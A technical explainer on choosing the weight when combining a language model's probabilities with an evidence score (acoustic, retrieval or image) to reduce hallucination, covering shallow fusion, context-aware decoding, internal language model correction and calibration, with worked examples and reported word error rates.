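# Mixing a language model's predictions with an external evidence score to reduce hallucination: choosing the weight and recognising failure

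## What is mixed, and the two errors the weight trades against each other

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. Many systems use such a model to put evidence into words or to answer questions from it. The evidence may be a recording, an image, a passage retrieved by a search engine, or a scan of brain activity. When the output reads well but the evidence does not support it, researchers call this hallucination.

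One family of methods for reducing hallucination works during generation and needs no retraining. The system gives each candidate token or sentence two scores. The first is the prior, the probability that the language model assigns to the candidate without the evidence. The second is the evidence score, which measures how well the candidate fits the evidence. A mixing weight sets how much each score counts relative to the other. Too little weight on the evidence causes a different kind of error from too much, so most of the difficulty lies in choosing the weight.

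### From probabilities to text

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program picks "all", the model computes new probabilities for the word after it, and "the" gets 0.77. The probability of the two words together is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Over a whole paragraph such products become tiny, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, here −0.82 + (−0.26) = −1.08. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text.

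The program still needs a rule for picking tokens. Greedy choice takes the most probable token at every step, which requires little compute but cannot revise earlier choices. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) show a program translating "L'amitié est magique" (friendship is magic) that writes "friendship requires" and then cannot repair the sentence. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin point out that although each odd token in the long tail is very improbable, together they hold enough probability to produce weird sentences fairly often. The tail also matters for mixing, because a second score can make one of those tokens the top choice.

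Beam search lies between greedy choice and a search through every possible text, which is infeasible because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. It keeps the K best partial texts, where K is usually five to ten, extends each by one token, ranks the results by total log-probability and again keeps the best K. A system that mixes two scores can combine them at the ranking step.

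### Why likely text can be unsupported text

Training reduces the negative log-probability of each next token in the training text. This measures only how well the model fits text. A text-only model has no access to a recording, yet it can fluently continue the recording's transcript with whatever usually follows such words.

A model that does receive the recording is better placed, but it can still follow what it learned from text instead. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, collected failures of this kind from four speech recognisers built on large language models. Some outputs rendered a phrase that mixed Chinese and English in only one of the two languages. In other cases, the speaker said something like "please translate" and the recogniser carried out the instruction instead of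 transcribing it. Other transcripts repeated text in loops or left out most of the speech. This report calls the error evidence neglect, meaning that the output follows the prior whatever the evidence indicates.

### The noisy channel

The idea of multiplying two scores is much older than large language models. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls how the speech group that IBM set up in 1972 arrived at it. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in information theory, and they saw speech as transmission through a noisy channel. A sentence W goes in, an acoustic signal A comes out, and the recogniser has to work back from A to W. It picks the sentence for which

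P(A|W) × P(W)

is largest. P(A|W) is the probability of this signal if the speaker said W, and P(W) is the probability that a speaker would say W at all. By Bayes' rule, the product ranks sentences by how probable they are given the signal. IBM named the estimate of the first factor the acoustic model and the estimate of the second the language model, and both names stuck.

Neither factor is enough alone. Slides from a speech course at Columbia University compare "This is our room for a four hour period" with "This is hour room four a for our . period". The two sound alike, so an acoustic model provides almost no basis for choosing between them, while a language model scores the first much higher. But the language model alone would return its most probable sentence for every recording.

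Unlike later systems, IBM's first experiments used an exact P(W), because the test sentences came from an artificial grammar ("Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol"). Around 1978 the group moved on to real office correspondence and had to estimate P(W) from counts of three-word sequences. From then on both factors were estimates, each with its own errors, which may be a reason to weight one more than the other. There would be no reason to do so if both probabilities were exact.

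### Where the two scores come from

In the first of two common set-ups, separate models supply the scores. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version in speech recognition, shallow fusion. At each step of the beam search, shallow fusion adds the recogniser's log-probability for a token to λ times the log-probability from a language model trained only on text. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (Yang, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, which re-ranks a list of complete candidates after the recogniser has produced it. Re-ranking avoids the problem of the two models splitting words into different tokens, but it cannot recover a sentence that the recogniser left off the list.

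Shallow fusion differs from the IBM formula because a modern recogniser outputs the probability of the text given the sound, whereas the acoustic model gave the probability of the sound given the text. The recogniser has therefore already learned some patterns of language from its training transcripts, and adding a language model partly counts them twice. Peyghan and colleagues call the method a heuristic without a clear probabilistic foundation, but people still use it, and the same paper cites a comparison in which it had the lowest error rate among several ways of adding a language model.

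The second set-up uses one model twice. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model a question with and without external knowledge, such as a retrieved passage, and combines the two sets of probabilities. The evidence score of a token can then be the change in its log-probability when the passage is added. Say the token "1987" has probability 0.02 without the passage and 0.30 with it. Its probability rises fifteenfold, so its score is ln 15, or about +2.7. A token that is equally probable either way scores zero.

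This needs no second model, and the tokens match by construction, but the model must run twice for every token. The evidence score also depends on how well the model uses the passage. If the passage barely changes the probabilities, the differences are all near zero, and increasing the weight has little effect. A separate acoustic model avoids that problem but introduces its own errors.

### One sentence at three weights

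Suppose a farmer says "She kept the bees in the old barn" while a tractor idles nearby. The engine noise masks the first consonant of "bees" and blurs the gaps between the words after it. The recogniser has three candidates, shown below with invented scores. Each total is the log-prior plus τ times the evidence score, where the evidence exponent τ is the weight on the evidence. The recogniser picks the candidate with the highest total.

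| Candidate | Log-prior | Evidence score | Total at τ = 0.2 | Total at τ = 1 | Total at τ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She kept the keys in the old barn | −14 | −30 | **−20.0** | −44 | −254 |
| She kept the bees in the old barn | −17 | −24 | −21.8 | **−41** | −209 |
| She kept the peas sin thee hold barn | −41 | −20 | −45.0 | −61 | **−201** |

At an evidence weight of 0.2, the system writes "keys". The prior favours "keys" because people keep keys more often than bees, and the evidence against it counts for too little to change the result. This error is evidence neglect, and it produces a hallucination in the strict sense, a fluent sentence that the farmer did not say. At a weight of 1, the system gets the sentence right. At 8, it writes a string of near-words that matches the noisy signal, including the engine noise, more closely than the true sentence does. The prior favours the true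 sentence by 24 points, but the evidence favours the near-words by 4, which becomes 32 when multiplied by the weight. This second error is called semantic drift here, and it happens when too much evidence weight raises the scores of implausible tokens until the text stops making sense.

With these numbers, "bees" wins at any weight between 0.5 and 6, a wide range. But a louder engine or a rarer word would move both limits, and a system with one fixed weight has to use it for every sentence. The two errors also differ in how easily a reader catches them, since anyone can see that "peas sin thee hold barn" is wrong but would have to go back to the recording to find out that "keys" is.

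Kuang and colleagues tested something close to the extreme case on the speech recogniser Qwen3-ASR. Their method normally uses the audio score to choose only among tokens that the model rates nearly as high as its first choice. When they removed that limit and used the score to choose from the whole vocabulary, the word error rate on ordinary speech rose by more than 600 percentage points. (Word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so many extra words can take it far above 100%.) Yet their automatic detector counted 46.5% of the earlier hallucinations as gone, not far below the 53.1% with the limit in place. Someone who looked only at the detector's count would have thought the change moderately successful and missed the damage to ordinary speech recognition. The audio score in this test was makeshift,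 and its designers say it is not a calibrated probability. A better score would probably have done less damage.

From here on, "semantic drift" refers only to the effect of too much evidence weight. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) uses the term differently, for text that becomes less relevant, coherent or truthful as it goes on. The researchers asked LLaMa2-70B for 500 short biographies, had each fact checked, and looked for the point in each text that best divided correct facts from incorrect ones. A perfect division scores 1 and a text with no clear division scores about 0.5. The average was 0.78, so the model tended to get facts right first and wrong later. This drift comes with length and involves no mixing weight.

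### Which side the weight sits on

Papers apply the weight to different scores, so their values can't be compared directly. Peyghan and colleagues multiply only the language model's score by λ, so a larger λ gives the evidence less relative weight. Yang and colleagues multiply the recogniser's score by 1 − λ and the language model's by λ. A λ of 1 therefore counts the two scores equally in the first formula but ignores the evidence in the second. *Myovox* (2026), which decodes speech from the muscles of the face, reports its results by "acoustic scale", a weight on the evidence. The Columbia slides raise the language model's probability to a power α and include the question of whether α is really the acoustic model's weight.

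When ranking whole sentences, a weight λ on the language model gives the same order as an evidence exponent of 1/λ, because dividing every candidate's total by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. In the farmer's case, τ = 8 is equivalent to λ = 0.125. The totals become −31.75, −26.1 and −25.1, and the nonsense candidate still ranks first. In Yang and colleagues' form, the equivalent exponent is (1 − λ)/λ. Any other terms in the formula, such as a length penalty, must be divided too.

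The equivalence does not hold for sampling, which depends on the size of the gaps between totals as well as their order. If two candidates' totals differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is about 7.4 times as likely to be sampled. Halving the totals reduces this to about 2.7 times, although the same candidate still ranks first.

A weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores it multiplies. According to the Columbia slides, α is often between 10 and 20, which is equivalent to an evidence exponent between 0.05 and 0.1. An exponent this small mostly offsets the scale of the acoustic scores, so it is not a sign of extreme evidence neglect. That scale is large because the acoustic model adds up many more terms than the language model and treats neighbouring slices of sound as independent when they are not.

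Mixing requires access to token probabilities, or at least to scores for complete candidates. Many commercial services return only finished text. Peyghan and colleagues note that many speech recognisers run as proprietary cloud services, which users cannot modify. These users can still pass the transcript to another model for correction, but they no longer have two scores to mix, so there is no weight to set.

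## The combination formula and what the weight means

In the farmer's example, the system added log-probabilities. It could instead have averaged the probabilities, and the two methods can pick different tokens from the same scores. Suppose a language model and an evidence model each spread their probability over three tokens, and the system weights them equally.

| Token | Language model | Evidence | Linear mixture | Log-linear combination |
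|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.299 | 0.199 | 0.25 | **0.82** |
| C | 0.001 | 0.800 | **0.40** | 0.09 |

The linear mixture is a weighted average of the probabilities. Token C gets 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.80, or about 0.40, and wins. The log-linear combination is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. With weights of a half, each token gets the square root of the product of its two probabilities, which is 0.026 for A, 0.244 for B and 0.028 for C. After these are divided by their total so that they add up to 1, B wins with 0.82. Neither model ranks B first, but it is the only token that both give more than a tiny probability.

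### When to average and when to multiply

Sampling from a linear mixture is the same as picking one of the models at random and sampling from it. A product, by contrast, corresponds to the probability that all the models would draw the same token, as *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains. In the table, the mixture would draw A or C three times out of four, and each of these tokens has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under one of the models. That model must then continue a text it would almost never have produced, which can make its next predictions worse.

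Machine-learning researchers call the multiplied version a product of experts. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the contrast in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y)/p(y))

KL(q‖p), a sum over all candidates y, becomes large when q puts probability where p has very little, but much less so in the reverse case, so the order matters. If q is the combined distribution, the product minimises the weighted sum of KL(q‖p) over the models, so it gives very little probability to any token that is nearly impossible under one of them. The linear mixture minimises the weighted sum of KL(p‖q), so it keeps some probability on every token that is likely under at least one model.

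Multiplication suits most attempts to reduce hallucination, because the text should be both plausible and supported. However, a very low score from either model can nearly rule out a token. Suppose C is the name of a new drug that was missing from the language model's training text. With the other numbers unchanged, the language model would have to give C more than about 0.07 for it to overtake B, despite the evidence for C. In a linear mixture, one low score doesn't rule out a token, so this method suits cases where one source may contain the answer and the other nothing useful.

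Averaging is the conventional way to combine several language models during generation, according to *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026). But it has a ceiling. If one model answers 80% of questions correctly and another 60%, answers sampled from an equal mixture of the two will be right 70% of the time. Chan and colleagues prove that no choice of weights can lift this figure above the better model's 80%. (The limit applies to sampling. A system that always takes the mixture's top answer can do better, if the two models make different mistakes.)

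The same team compared the methods on tasks such as writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems, combining either two language models or one model under two prompts. Multiplying the two probabilities, or applying the stricter rule of taking the lower one, did better than averaging them and generally better than the best single model, except on multiple-choice questions. All the scores in these tests came from language models, so the results support multiplying in an acoustic or image score only by analogy.

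Multiplying probabilities token by token also gives different results from multiplying the probabilities of whole texts. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for endings that suited both. Multiplying at every token gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Generic words like "a" are likely first words under both prompts, and the token-level method can't check whether the complete ending is also likely under both. When the researchers prompted GPT-2 directly for someone who was both a physicist and an author, the resulting probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-text products but only 0.09 with the token-level scores. Most systems still combine scores at each token, or at each step of a beam search, so even a well-chosen weight is applied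 to an approximation of the whole-text product.

### Where a weight of 1 comes from

The weights of a half in the table were arbitrary. The right weights depend on what the evidence column contains. If it holds each token's probability after the model has seen the evidence, it already includes the prior, so it should be used alone, and C is the right choice with a probability of 0.80. If it instead holds how probable the evidence would be if each token were the true one, scaled to add up to 1, Bayes' rule multiplies the two columns without taking square roots, and B gets 0.98.

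The two readings are linked. Let x be the question and the text so far, y a candidate for the next token, and e the evidence. Bayes' rule states that

p(y|x, e) = p(y|x) × p(e|x, y) / p(e|x)

Write p_with(y) for the left-hand side, the probability with the evidence, and p_prior(y) for p(y|x), the probability without it. Dividing both sides by the prior gives

p_with(y) / p_prior(y) = p(e|x, y) / p(e|x)

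The denominator on the right is the same for every candidate, so the ratio of the two token probabilities is proportional to the likelihood, the probability of the evidence given the token. The earlier example could therefore use the fifteenfold rise in the probability of "1987" as an evidence score without a model computing the probability of a passage.

Raising this likelihood to the power τ and multiplying it by the prior gives

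p_prior(y) × (p_with(y) / p_prior(y))^τ = p_prior(y)^(1−τ) × p_with(y)^τ

and the system rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0 only the prior remains. At τ = 1 the prior cancels out of the right-hand side and leaves p_with, the answer from Bayes' rule. At τ = 2 the system treats the evidence as if a second, independent piece of evidence had arrived with exactly the same content.

The derivation assumes that p_prior and p_with come from one consistent set of probabilities. Ordinary training does not enforce this, so a language model's predictions with and without a passage may not meet the condition. If they don't, the likelihood implied by their ratio may be a poor estimate.

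### Below 1 and above 1

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the distributions this formula produces the "power family" and proves that each one is the unique best solution to a trade-off between the prior and the with-evidence probabilities.

For τ between 0 and 1, called interpolation here, the combined distribution is the one closest to the prior, as measured by KL(q‖p_prior), among all distributions q with KL(q‖p_with) at most ε. This distribution belongs to the power family. A smaller ε gives a larger τ, which reaches 1 at ε = 0.

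For τ above 1, or extrapolation, the best q minimises

KL(q‖p_with) − η × KL(q‖p_prior)

where η is at least 0 and below 1, and τ = 1/(1 − η). Because of the minus sign, the solution gains from being far from the prior. At η = 0.5 the exponent is 2, and it grows without limit as η approaches 1. These results justify the form of the formula, but they leave the weight open, because someone still has to choose ε or η.

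To see what the weight does, suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under the prior and 0.3 and 0.7 with the evidence.

| τ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The lead changes near τ = 0.62. To find this point, Jiang and colleagues use log-odds, the logarithm of one token's probability divided by the other's. Here the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 under the prior and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 with the evidence. In the power family they change in a straight line as τ increases:

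log-odds at τ = (1 − τ) × prior log-odds + τ × with-evidence log-odds

They reach zero at τ = 1.39/(1.39 + 0.85) = 0.62, which is the reversal threshold for this pair. The threshold always lies between 0 and 1 when the prior and the with-evidence probabilities favour different tokens. The output follows the prior when τ is below the threshold and the evidence when τ is above it.

Whether that is good depends on which token is true. If the evidence is right, any τ under 0.62 produces evidence neglect. If the evidence is wrong, for instance because a retrieved passage contains an error, any τ over 0.62 replaces a correct answer with an incorrect one, and raising τ past 1 increases the system's confidence in the mistake. So a fixed weight cannot handle both cases, as Jiang and colleagues also found in question-answering experiments.

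Extrapolation can change which token is most probable even when the prior and the with-evidence probabilities favour the same one, whereas interpolation cannot. Suppose two tokens have prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and with-evidence probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At τ = 2 the formula squares the with-evidence probabilities and divides them by the prior, which gives 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 and 0.16/0.1 = 1.6. After normalising, the first token's probability is only 0.2. The evidence only reduced it from 0.9 to 0.6, but τ = 2 applies that reduction twice. The same can happen in the choice between continuing and stopping, so extrapolation can also make answers too long or too short.

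Extrapolation is still common in question answering. Context-aware decoding (CAD) runs one model with and without a passage and amplifies the difference by a strength α. In the power family this is τ = 1 + α, so the common setting α = 1 counts the passage twice. The exponent used in a method's code may also differ from the one in its published formula. The formula for CoCoA, a related method, interpolates, but Jiang and colleagues point out that the default settings in its public code amount to τ = 1.5.

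### Why the best weight is often not 1

Statisticians use the same exponent when they estimate a model's parameters from data, and usually call it the learning rate or temperature. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) notes that τ = 1 makes the best use of the data if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, a smaller exponent can make the results more robust in small to moderate samples. In larger samples, the exponent hardly affects predictions. This may not hold for a system that transcribes one noisy word, because its only evidence is one short stretch of sound.

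Both of the models being mixed are wrong to some degree. Suppose an acoustic model rates the sound as 100 times more probable under one word than under another, when the true ratio is 10. An exponent of 0.5 corrects this, since the square root of 100 is 10. A model that underuses its passage has the opposite fault, and an exponent above 1 can compensate. This is the best argument for CAD. Errors in the prior matter just as much, so if the language model is overconfident, the evidence needs more relative weight. Calibrating a model before mixing, so that its confidence matches how often it is right, removes some of these errors.

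A single exponent can only strengthen or weaken all the evidence scores together, so it cannot correct a model that is overconfident about names and underconfident about verbs. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes a similar limit in statistics, where one learning rate cannot in general correct the stated uncertainty of every parameter at once. Because the exponent compensates for faults in the model, the model's own probabilities are a poor basis for choosing it. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) recommends an outside criterion, such as the model's prediction error on test data.

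The second reason is that pieces of evidence may overlap. Some acoustic models, for example, treat neighbouring slices of sound, or frames, as independent. Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, call this a very strong assumption. Frames are often 10 milliseconds apart, so a vowel that lasts 100 milliseconds covers ten of them. If each frame fits one vowel 1.5 times as well as another, multiplying the ten ratios favours that vowel by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. But if the ten frames were copies of one another, the true ratio would still be 1.5 to 1, and the right exponent for the product would be 0.1. Real frames are between copies and independent observations.

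*Calibration of Phone Likelihoods in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016) calls this the most appealing explanation in the literature for the extra weight that such systems put on the language model. It also cites another explanation, that the two models are trained on different sources and so each needs its own scale. Retrieved passages can overlap too. If five websites copy one news report, a system that multiplies in a likelihood for each website counts the report five times.

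### When the prior counts twice

The third reason is that shallow fusion double counts the prior. It adds an external language model to a modern recogniser that has already learned its own prior, called the internal language model.

Suppose "keys" is ten times as common as "bees" in a recogniser's training transcripts, but a farmer's recording fits "bees" three times as well. The recogniser then favours "keys" by 10 to 3. An external language model trained on text about beekeeping favours "bees" by 2 to 1. Shallow fusion with λ = 1 multiplies these ratios and still favours "keys", by 10 to 6. Without the internal prior that the recogniser learned from its transcripts, the recording and the external model together would favour "bees" by 6 to 1. Raising λ above about 1.7 would also give "bees", but the heavier weight would apply to every other word as well.

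The remedy is to divide by the internal prior. In logarithms, the corrected fusion score is

log p(text|sound) + β × log p_external(text) − γ × log p_internal(text)

and shallow fusion is the same formula with γ = 0. Zeyer, Merboldt and colleagues (2021), in *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction*, derive it from Bayes' rule, which gives β = γ = 1 if all three models are accurate. CAD fits the pattern too. At α = 1 it ranks tokens by their log-probability with the passage minus half of their log-probability without it, so it removes part of a prior and puts nothing in its place.

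The internal prior is hard to obtain, because an exact value would require averaging the recogniser's output over all possible recordings. *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) gives this as the reason why shallow fusion leaves the term out. There are several ways to estimate it:

- McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, train a separate language model on the recogniser's training transcripts.
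- Zeyer and colleagues run the recogniser with its audio input replaced by zeros or by an average over the recording.
- Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, train a small language model to imitate the recogniser's outputs.

The table below gives their word error rates, in per cent, alongside those from *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Futami and Kawahara, 2026), which uses the first method. An arrow means that the recogniser was trained on one kind of speech and tested on another.

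| Study | Speech | No external model | Shallow fusion | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDermott and colleagues | YouTube → voice search | 17.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| Zeyer and colleagues | Audiobooks | 8.6 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Yang, Phan and colleagues | Audiobooks | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Yang, Phan and colleagues | Audiobooks → TED talks | 18.7 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| Futami and Kawahara | Everyday → academic talks (Japanese, errors in characters) | 13.9 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
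| Futami and Kawahara | Audiobooks → company earnings calls | 11.2 | 9.1 | 9.0 |

The correction lowered the error rate in every row. In the first four, it removed roughly 10 to 14% of the errors that shallow fusion had left. In the last two, where the recognisers are built on large language models, it removed only 1 to 2% and required running a third model of about a billion parameters. One study is not enough to show that the benefit has gone for this newer type of recogniser, which many developers now build.

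The benefit also shrinks when the recogniser has been trained on speech like the kind it will transcribe. When McDermott and colleagues further trained their YouTube recogniser on 21,000 hours of voice-search recordings, the error rate was 7.7% with shallow fusion and 7.4% with the corrected score. This fits the theory, since the old prior does less harm when it resembles the new one.

Removing a double count may account for less of the gain than the derivation suggests. At many time steps these recognisers output a blank instead of a token. Log-probabilities are never positive, so subtracting the internal model's log-probability raises the score of every real token but leaves the blank's score unchanged. The recogniser then outputs more tokens and omits fewer words. Yang, Phan and colleagues think this explains most of the gain on audiobooks, where a crude estimate of the internal prior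 that ignored the preceding words had an error rate of 4.9%, compared with 4.8% for the best method. An accurate prior mattered more on the TED talks, where the vocabulary and phrasing had changed. The crude estimate had an error rate of 14.9% there, and the best method 13.8%.

The best weights also differ from the theoretical values. When McDermott and colleagues kept β and γ equal and tried values from 0 to 1 on held-out recordings, the error rate was lowest near 0.5, at 13.1%. At 1, the value from Bayes' rule, it was about 16.4%, which loses more than two thirds of the improvement over the 18% error rate without any language model. The researchers call the need for such weights a clear weakness of their method. They suggest that the recogniser's internal prior may be more limited than the separate language model used to approximate it, in which case subtracting the full amount would remove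 too much. Zeyer and colleagues also found that their results were very sensitive to the weights.

Some developers have a reason to keep part of the internal prior. In *A Likelihood Ratio Based Domain Adaptation Method for E2E Models*, Choudhury, Gandhe and colleagues wanted Amazon's voice assistant to learn new topics without getting worse at requests it already handled. They compared a language model of the new topics with one of ordinary requests, and boosted only words and phrases that were far more probable under the first. "Freiburg", in a request about a football match, got a large boost, while "play some music" got none. Over 144 new topics, the method cut word errors by 2.6% on average, while errors on ordinary requests rose by 0.3%.

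Plain shallow fusion remains in use even among researchers who know the correction well. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argued in *On Language Model Integration for RNN Transducer based Speech Recognition* that a mismatch between the internal and external language models can limit shallow fusion. They worked at RWTH Aachen University, as did the teams led by Zeyer and by Yang. *LLMs and Speech* (Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026), also from Aachen, still used the uncorrected formula with one adjustable weight. On speech like that in the training data, this beat recognisers that feed the sound directly into a large language model, with a word error rate of 5.7% against 6.1% for the largest model tested.

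## Making the evidence score comparable with the language model's

The weights derived from Bayes' rule assume that both scores are log-probabilities from accurate models. Many evidence scores have a different scale, and some are not probabilities, so developers usually have to adjust them before mixing.

### What kind of number the score is

An old-style acoustic model's log-likelihood fits the formula directly, while a modern recogniser's output includes an internal prior that the developer may want to subtract. Other systems only measure similarity. An image model, for example, may turn a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1. At a weight of 1, this score can change the gap between two captions by at most 2, although the language model's log-probabilities for them may differ by 20. A larger weight can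 make up for the difference in scale, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine the weight's value.

Kuang and colleagues also use a similarity score, but they limit its influence instead of weighting it. Their method, likelihood-constrained acoustic reranking, takes these steps for every token:

1. The recogniser computes its usual log-probabilities and finds its top token.
2. It keeps only the tokens whose log-probability is within a margin δ of the top token's. The main tests used δ = 0.60, which keeps tokens with at least 55% of the top token's probability.
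3. It checks how much attention (a weight that the network computes for each part of its input) each stretch of audio received in its last four layers. It uses these weights to average its internal representations of the audio.
4. It feeds this average into its output layer, which normally converts the network's final state into a score for every token.
5. It picks the kept token with the highest score from step 4.

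This score is uncalibrated because the output layer was not trained on averaged audio. But the method uses the score only to rank the kept tokens, and doubling every log-score would not change the ranking. The method therefore needs no mixing weight, and δ alone determines how much influence the audio score can have.

At δ = 0.60, the audio score has very little influence. To pass the limit, a token needs at least 55% of the top token's probability. If the recogniser gives its top token a probability above about 0.65, no other token can pass, and the audio score has no effect. On Qwen3-ASR, an average of 1.08 tokens per step passed the limit, and the method changed the chosen token at 4% of steps.

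The researchers tested four recognisers on 8,800 transcripts in which an automatic detector had found a hallucination. With the method switched on, the detector found no hallucination in 3,997 of them (45%). However, when these 3,997 were compared with the correct transcripts, only 28.8% were faithful, meaning that at most a tenth of their content was wrong. Another 52.0% had ordinary recognition errors, and the rest still contained a hallucination of the same or another kind. So about 13% of the 8,800 became faithful transcripts.

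The detector's count was also misleading about where the method worked best. The detector cleared 60% of the transcripts in a test set built from existing recordings and 31% in a set of synthetic speech. But only 17% of the cleared transcripts in the first set were faithful, compared with 52% in the second.

The method did little harm to ordinary speech recognition, changing word error rates on English audiobooks by about 0.1 percentage points or less. But much of its benefit seems to come from reconsidering close decisions, with or without the audio score. When the researchers chose among the same kept tokens by comparing the recogniser's own layers instead of using the audio score, the detector no longer flagged 46.0% of Qwen3-ASR's hallucinations, compared with 53.1% for the full method.

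### Calibrating each model

If a score is a probability, the next step is to check its calibration. Of 100 tokens to which a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 0.8, about 80 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident and that a correction with a single number, called temperature scaling, usually worked well. A network computes a raw score z, or logit, for each option before it converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides each logit by a number T first:

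probability of option i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A larger T makes them more even, and a T close to 0 gives nearly all the probability to the top option. The options stay in the same order, so the model's own accuracy does not change. To set T, a developer runs the model on held-out examples and chooses the value that maximizes the total log-probability of the correct answers.

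For one image classifier, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, fitted the quirks of the held-out set and increased the gap to 25.5%. Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out examples resemble those the system handles in use, so a temperature fitted on clear recordings may be wrong for a farmer speaking beside a tractor.

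Overconfidence does more damage when a system mixes two models. Suppose a language model favours "keys" over "bees" by 999 to 1, and an acoustic model favours "bees" by 19 to 1. With both weights at 1, the system multiplies the odds and writes "keys", by about 53 to 1. But suppose that when the language model is this confident, it is right only nine times in ten on held-out text. Its odds should then be 9 to 1, which a temperature of about 3.1 produces, since ln 999 is about 3.1 times ln 9. With this correction, the system writes "bees", by about 2 to 1. Before it, the language model's score counted about three times as much as its accuracy justified, even though the two weights were equal.

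In a log-linear combination, changing the temperature has the same effect as changing the weight. Dividing the language model's logits by 3.1 ranks the next tokens the same way as setting λ to 1/3.1, or 0.32. The match is only approximate for whole sentences, because each step then adds a constant that differs between candidates. Developers who tune λ on held-out data therefore already correct for overconfidence. Calibrating first still gives them a sensible starting value and lets them replace one of the models later without restarting the search from scratch.

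Temperature and weight are not interchangeable in a linear mixture. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that temperature-scaling the models before averaging can change which answer ranks highest, unlike scaling the average afterwards.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *It's Never Too Late*, used a linear mixture to correct speech transcripts. A language model generated a corrected transcript from several candidates, while a small speech recogniser supplied token probabilities from the audio. The researchers used 200 held-out examples to set each model's temperature so that its average confidence matched its accuracy. Before scaling, nearly all of the language model's tokens had a probability above 0.9. Its average confidence in these tokens was 99.9%, but only 96.5% were correct. Scaling lowered this confidence to 97.0%.

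The table gives the word error rates on spoken questions about air travel.

| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 4.67% |
| Language model alone | 1.61% |
| Mixture, calibrated, equal weights | 1.57% |
| Mixture, not calibrated, tuned weights | 1.36% |
| Mixture, calibrated, tuned weights | 1.33% |

Tuning the weights helped much more than calibration. That makes sense, since the recogniser made nearly three times as many errors as the language model, and calibration does not make the recogniser more accurate. Calibration mattered more when the weight depended on the language model's uncertainty at each token, cutting the error rate from 1.39% to 1.24%.

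*Representation Before Weighting* (2026) reports a similar result for two vision models that label objects in 3D scans. Calibration reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 29.2% to 1.5% for one model and from 43.3% to 0.7% for the other. But weighting the models by their calibrated confidence scored 34.5 on the benchmark, slightly below the 34.9 of a plain average. According to the paper, this is because a good mixture also depends on which objects each model can recognise and on whether the models make the same mistakes.

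Skipping calibration is still risky when the models were trained differently. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that classifiers trained on labelled examples tend to put most of their probability on one answer, while models trained to match images with captions spread it more evenly. A mixture that gives more weight to the more confident model will therefore favour the classifiers, whether or not they are better.

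### Standardising scores that share no scale

A similarity score may have no natural link to a probability. Developers can standardise such a score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives the number of standard deviations it is above or below average. They then standardise the language model's score in the same way and take a weighted sum of the two.

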